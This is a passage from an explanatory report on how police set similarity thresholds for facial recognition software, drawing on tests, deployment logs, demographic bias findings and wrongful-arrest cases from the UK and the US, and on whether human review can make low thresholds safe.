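All three tests used favourable pictures. Staff generally retook a still if it was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. Mansfield warns that worse images may give worse results. The recruits' gallery photographs were also at most a day or two old, whereas a real watchlist may contain a ten-year-old custody photo or a snapshot from a relative.

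NPL also left out the officers who accept or reject each match. The official response to the 2025 results, in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, expressed confidence that police training and procedures protect the public from the bias, but NPL's tests can neither support nor refute this. The government has asked the police inspectorate to look into it.

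### NIST's comparisons between products

NIST compares products at a fixed error rate rather than a fixed score. Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms in its tests all miss fewer than 1% of true matches when NIST holds false positives at 0.3%. Each algorithm needs its own threshold to reach that false positive rate. These are the best performers, so a police force using another product or an older version cannot assume the same results.

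To measure demographic differences, NIST applies one threshold to a product and compares false match rates across groups. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that the highest group rate for Corsight's 2022 algorithm was 113 times the lowest, compared with five times for an Idemia product. Older West African women had the highest rate with both. The figures come from one-to-one comparisons, so they show how much false match rates can vary between groups at one threshold, but not how many false alerts a police search would produce.

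### Essex Police and the borrowed threshold

Essex Police began using Corsight's software for live facial recognition in August 2024. In an equality impact assessment, which considers whether a policy might discriminate, the force said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false alerts were equitable at that level. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, obtained the assessment. Computer Weekly reported that the number came from NPL's tests of NEC's software, which Essex did not use.

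NPL's later results show why a threshold chosen for one product could not be reused for another. At 0.6, NEC's product made false matches in 0.25% of walk-throughs, while Corsight's made them in 0.05% at 60, the equivalent point on its scale of 100. Cognitec's software made them in almost a third of searches even at 0.7. Copying 0.6 would therefore have produced few false matches with Corsight's product but a great many with Cognitec's, and Essex could not have known which to expect without testing its own product.

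Essex did not use 0.6 either. In the force's revised *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) gives the threshold as 55 in every deployment and acknowledges that thresholds are "bespoke to the specific software". Before launch, the force had tried the system on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities and recorded no false alerts at 0.45, but it chose 55 to be safer. That was wise, because NPL later found significant demographic differences at 45, and a small local trial could easily miss such differences.

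Responding to the criticism in 2025, Essex Police told Computer Weekly that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. The force also reported one false alert in 1.7 million scanned faces and said NPL would test the software. It did not explain why it had relied on results for a different product. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate".

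The assessment also relied on a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which Jennings derives by subtracting the lowest false match rate among four groups in NIST's test (0.0005, for white women) from the highest (0.0011, for Black women). The subtraction makes the gap look tiny, although one rate is more than twice the other. Both rates are far too high for street use. With 2,000 faces on the watchlist, about the Essex average, a rate of 0.0011 would produce roughly two false matches for every Black woman who walked past. The test must have used a much looser threshold than Essex did.

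Two evaluations of the right product followed, with different results. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras in February 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the system identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, compared with 89% in NPL's test. False alerts were extremely rare in both. Cambridge also found that the system's correct identification rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black participants than for white ones. NPL saw a similar tendency among men but did not find it significant. The difference in overall accuracy may come from the test conditions, since NPL replayed old video, or from changes to the software. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the independent committee advising Essex Police urged the force to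 ask both teams together for an explanation and to plan regular testing.

Poor watchlist photographs were causing false alerts at a threshold of 55. Jennings describes one in October 2024, which the force traced to a thumbnail image, and three in nine days in August 2025. One of the three scored 55.19, so a slightly higher threshold would have stopped it. Another scored 75.46, from a side-on photograph of a missing child, although NPL had seen no false alerts above 61. With a threshold high enough to block that alert, the system would have missed many wanted people. Controlling the images was the sensible remedy, and the force raised the minimum face size for both watchlist photographs and live video. However, the missing child's photograph was a large file, so a size limit might not have excluded it.

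Essex stopped deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to the false alerts and the Cambridge findings, while a spokesperson quoted in Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* cited potential bias. Big Brother Watch (2026) said its warnings had proved correct, and it was right about the lack of product-specific testing.

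After the studies, the force kept the threshold at 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes this partly to advice from Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, that lowering it to 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alerts by 0.23. The false alert figure fits NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000 faces. With 2,000 faces, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or one extra false alert per 39,000 people, so the case against 51 is weaker than it sounds. A better reason for caution is that the extra false alerts would probably fall mostly on Black people. The force also says neither study found that the software falsely identifies people disproportionately. That is fair at 55, but NPL found significant differences at 50 and below.

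The force recorded four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces before the pause. At NPL's rate for a threshold of 55, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, there would have been around 50. Black recruits made up over a quarter of NPL's sample and accounted for most of its false alerts, so a whiter population in Essex may explain part of the gap. The force may also have counted some people's faces more than once.

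Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement of no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces. This is encouraging about false alerts, but nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed, so it could be finding half of those who walk past or nine-tenths.

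## Thresholds in police use

Police use similarity scores in two ways. In live facial recognition, a score at or above the threshold triggers an alert, and an officer on the street decides how to respond, as the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* explains. In a retrospective search, the software returns a candidate list. An operator checks the most similar faces and passes any match to the investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office.

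An alert system makes a false match when a passer-by looks enough like someone on the watchlist to reach the threshold. If the threshold is high, a camera may run all day without an alert. A candidate list with no minimum score, by contrast, is never empty. If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, the list contains only innocent people, those who most resemble the culprit, and its length determines how many of them the operator sees. Some systems combine the two methods and list only faces that score above a minimum.

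### Five faces for every search in Washington County

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was an early police user of Rekognition. Its analyst, Chris Adzima, loaded 300,000 mugshots into the service. According to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017), a search returned up to five faces, each with a similarity above 50%.

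By early 2019 the office had no minimum confidence score. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson told Gizmodo, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald, deputies received five faces for every search, however low the scores, which they were not shown.

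Adzima had given a reason for keeping low-scoring matches. In June 2017 he told Route Fifty (2017) that the top similarity score in most successful searches was around 90%, 85% or lower, and that the top-scoring face was usually not the one that mattered. If that was right, following Amazon's later advice to use a 99% threshold would have discarded most of the leads the county valued.

A list of five different people contains at least four wrong ones. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in a year. At five people per search, they would have seen at least 4,000 wrong faces. Their office credited the system with dozens of arrests.

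Amazon defended the practice by saying that it produces extra leads and that people review each one. After the Post asked about the practice, Amazon added to its guidelines that officers should manually review all matches before detaining anyone and should not act on a search alone. Search and arrest counts do not measure how reliably deputies discarded wrong matches or how many people they questioned by mistake.

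Hiding the scores could keep deputies from putting too much trust in a match because it is marked "92%", which is a particular risk if the top-scoring candidate is often the wrong person. But without scores, deputies cannot tell whether the top candidate is a strong resemblance or only the closest of several poor matches.

The county also searched with artists' sketches. Flawed Face Data, an investigation of the images that US police put into these systems, reproduces an AWS slide that presents one such search as a real-world example. With no minimum score, a search returns five candidates even when the image is a sketch, which records only a witness's memory of a face.

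### Raising and lowering the threshold on the Police National Database

The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, and its software returns only candidates above a minimum score. The journalists Wilding and Boffey used police documents to reconstruct what happened when police chiefs raised that minimum (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

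In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the police reversed the decision the following month.

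Only one in four searches that had produced a possible match still did so at the new threshold. Possible matches include both right and wrong faces, so the lost candidates might have been mostly culprits or mostly innocent people. To find out, the police needed to follow up a sample of leads at the old threshold and count how many of the correct ones scored too low for the new one. NPL's tests used clear stills, so they cannot answer this question.

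Scottish figures suggest that correct matches are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or about 2%. Those searches covered a child abuse image database as well as the Police National Database, and Scottish police may record successes differently from other forces. But if the rate elsewhere were close to 2%, most searches that returned a possible match would have found only the wrong person, even at the higher threshold. That threshold could also have lost some of the few correct matches.

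According to the council's documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review results before anyone takes further action, and that the department had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". According to the Morning Star, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said forces had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Charlie Whelton of the campaign group Liberty (2025) called the decision to keep using a system that police knew was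 biased "deeply troubling".

The police had a legitimate worry, since losing a lead can leave a rapist free. But they justified the reversal by the number of leads, so each wrongly suggested person counted in its favour.

Outsiders could not check the decision. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the database was using.

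In August 2026, the ICO urged police forces to improve how they govern face recognition data. Its review found weaker compliance in retrospective searches than in live use (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). That November, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog (Home Office, 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*).

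A week later, the police inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, reports that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had expected the new algorithm to be running in 2026, but either it was not in use when the inspectors looked or it had not removed the problem.

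### London's live cameras

The Metropolitan Police logs the threshold, watchlist size and alerts for every live facial recognition deployment. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers 6 January to 16 October, and every entry has a threshold of 0.64. The entries total about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and roughly 1,500 arrests.

The system raised one false alert for every 273,000 faces, and about 0.6% of its alerts were false. With some 18,000 people on a typical watchlist, that is about one false match in every five billion comparisons. Some entries in the log are inconsistent. In addition, about 50 alerts are recorded as true but unconfirmed, and about a dozen are unclassified. Even if all of these were false, fewer than 3% of alerts would be false.

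These results are much better than those of the force's early trials. In 2019 the Met put its error rate at one in 1,000 faces. Fussey and Daragh Murray, who reviewed six of the trials for the University of Essex, could verify only 8 of 42 matches, and newspapers reported that 81% were wrong. The two figures can both be right, because the Met divided its errors by the number of faces scanned, while the newspapers divided them by the number of matches. The software, settings and watchlists have changed since then, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the threshold alone.

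The old dispute could easily recur at London's railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The error rate was lower than the Met's per face scanned, but 100% per alert. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000, without face recognition leading directly to an arrest.

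By contrast, the Met made 173 arrests in a six-month pilot in Croydon in which over 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Few people on the watchlist may have used the stations, or the system may have missed them. The false alert rate would be low in either case. The Met's log does not count missed matches either, and in NPL's test the Met's software recognised only 79% of people at a threshold of 0.64.

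The remaining false alerts may be unevenly distributed across racial groups. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned over three million faces, and eight of its ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

That is hard to accept. If each false alert were equally likely to fall on anyone scanned, it would be surprising for eight or more out of ten to fall on Black people unless nearly half of those scanned were Black, a far higher share than in London's population. (At 40%, the probability would be about 1.2%.) The Met may have used another baseline, such as the make-up of its watchlist, which could explain the imbalance but would not reduce it. Ten errors are too few to measure the size of the gap.

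### Wrongful arrests

By June 2026, US police had made over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. A count in March was nine or more. The two totals may be based on different criteria, so the difference is not necessarily three or four new cases. Both are minimums, because a wrongly arrested person may never learn that police ran a face search.

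Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had used a poor still from the shop's security video, and its candidate list included an old driving licence photo of Williams. Police then showed that photo and others to a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based only on a face search, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

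The image was poor, but the line-up was the worse failure. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then confirmed the resemblance from the same video. A minimum score might have kept Williams off the list, but it is unknown whether it would also have excluded the real thief.

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail over a fraud case in Fargo, North Dakota, and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the police deny wrongdoing.

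Lipps's score, her rank among the candidates and any minimum score are unknown, so nobody can say that the threshold was wrong. A false match started the case but does not by itself explain why she was jailed for six months. The central questions are what other evidence the police had and whether anyone checked where she was at the time of the fraud.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.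 If so, the detective's failure to follow the policy explains the arrest better than the threshold does.

A higher threshold might not have helped in Reno, Nevada, where the false match came from a private security system. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) covers the resulting lawsuit. Casino staff reportedly told the arresting officer that their software had found a 100% match, a score that would pass any threshold.

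### Can human review make a low threshold safe?

Some evidence suggests that review works. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from Police National Database searches, although they ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. But Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. SC Media reports that Big Brother Watch has since cited the case of a man UK police wrongly arrested after a match. The SC Media report does not identify the system used.

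The Met also reported no arrests from false live alerts in the year to September 2025, but there were only ten such alerts, so reviewers had very few errors to catch. This is good evidence for combining a high threshold with review, but it gives little support for replacing the threshold with review.

Officers can still make mistakes when they check a match face to face. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, told Wilding and Boffey that after a false alert, officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. In the early London trials, officers dismissed 16 of the 42 matches as not credible and stopped 22 of the remaining 26 people. Fourteen of those stopped were the wrong person, so the officers improved on the software's results but were still wrong in most stops.

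Reviewers struggle partly because the software gives them the hardest cases. A search of 19 million photographs returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, who are harder to rule out than randomly chosen ones. The blurred image that caused the software's error can also mislead the reviewer.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues measured how often people make errors when reviewing candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but highly trained facial examiners did better than both by 20 percentage points. Passport photographs are usually clearer than stills from a shop camera.

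The outcome depends heavily on the kind of review, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being the culprit, or odds of one to four. If an operator accepts 80% of correct candidates and 20% of lookalikes, acceptance multiplies the odds by four and makes them even, so half of the people the operator approves are innocent.

A second operator looking at the same two pictures will add less than the first, because the same resemblance is likely to fool both. In an invented example, if a detective instead checks alibis and clears nine in ten of the innocent people but none of the guilty, the odds that a remaining person is guilty rise to ten to one. This is why bank records or phone locations can be far more useful than another look at the face.

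The inspectorate's 2026 report suggests that British police do not always make such checks. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with images that were blurred or showed several faces. The report does not establish how common these failures are, but it undercuts the Home Office's assurance that trained officers carefully review results before anyone acts.

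Grother's case for a near-zero threshold in a serious investigation therefore holds only if investigators must find separate evidence before an arrest. A low threshold is much harder to defend for routine searches by officers who may mistake a lead for an identification. Some critics object to police use at any threshold. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate.

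A force that relies on reviewers could at least measure their accuracy. It could occasionally give them a candidate list with the right face removed and count how often they pick someone anyway.
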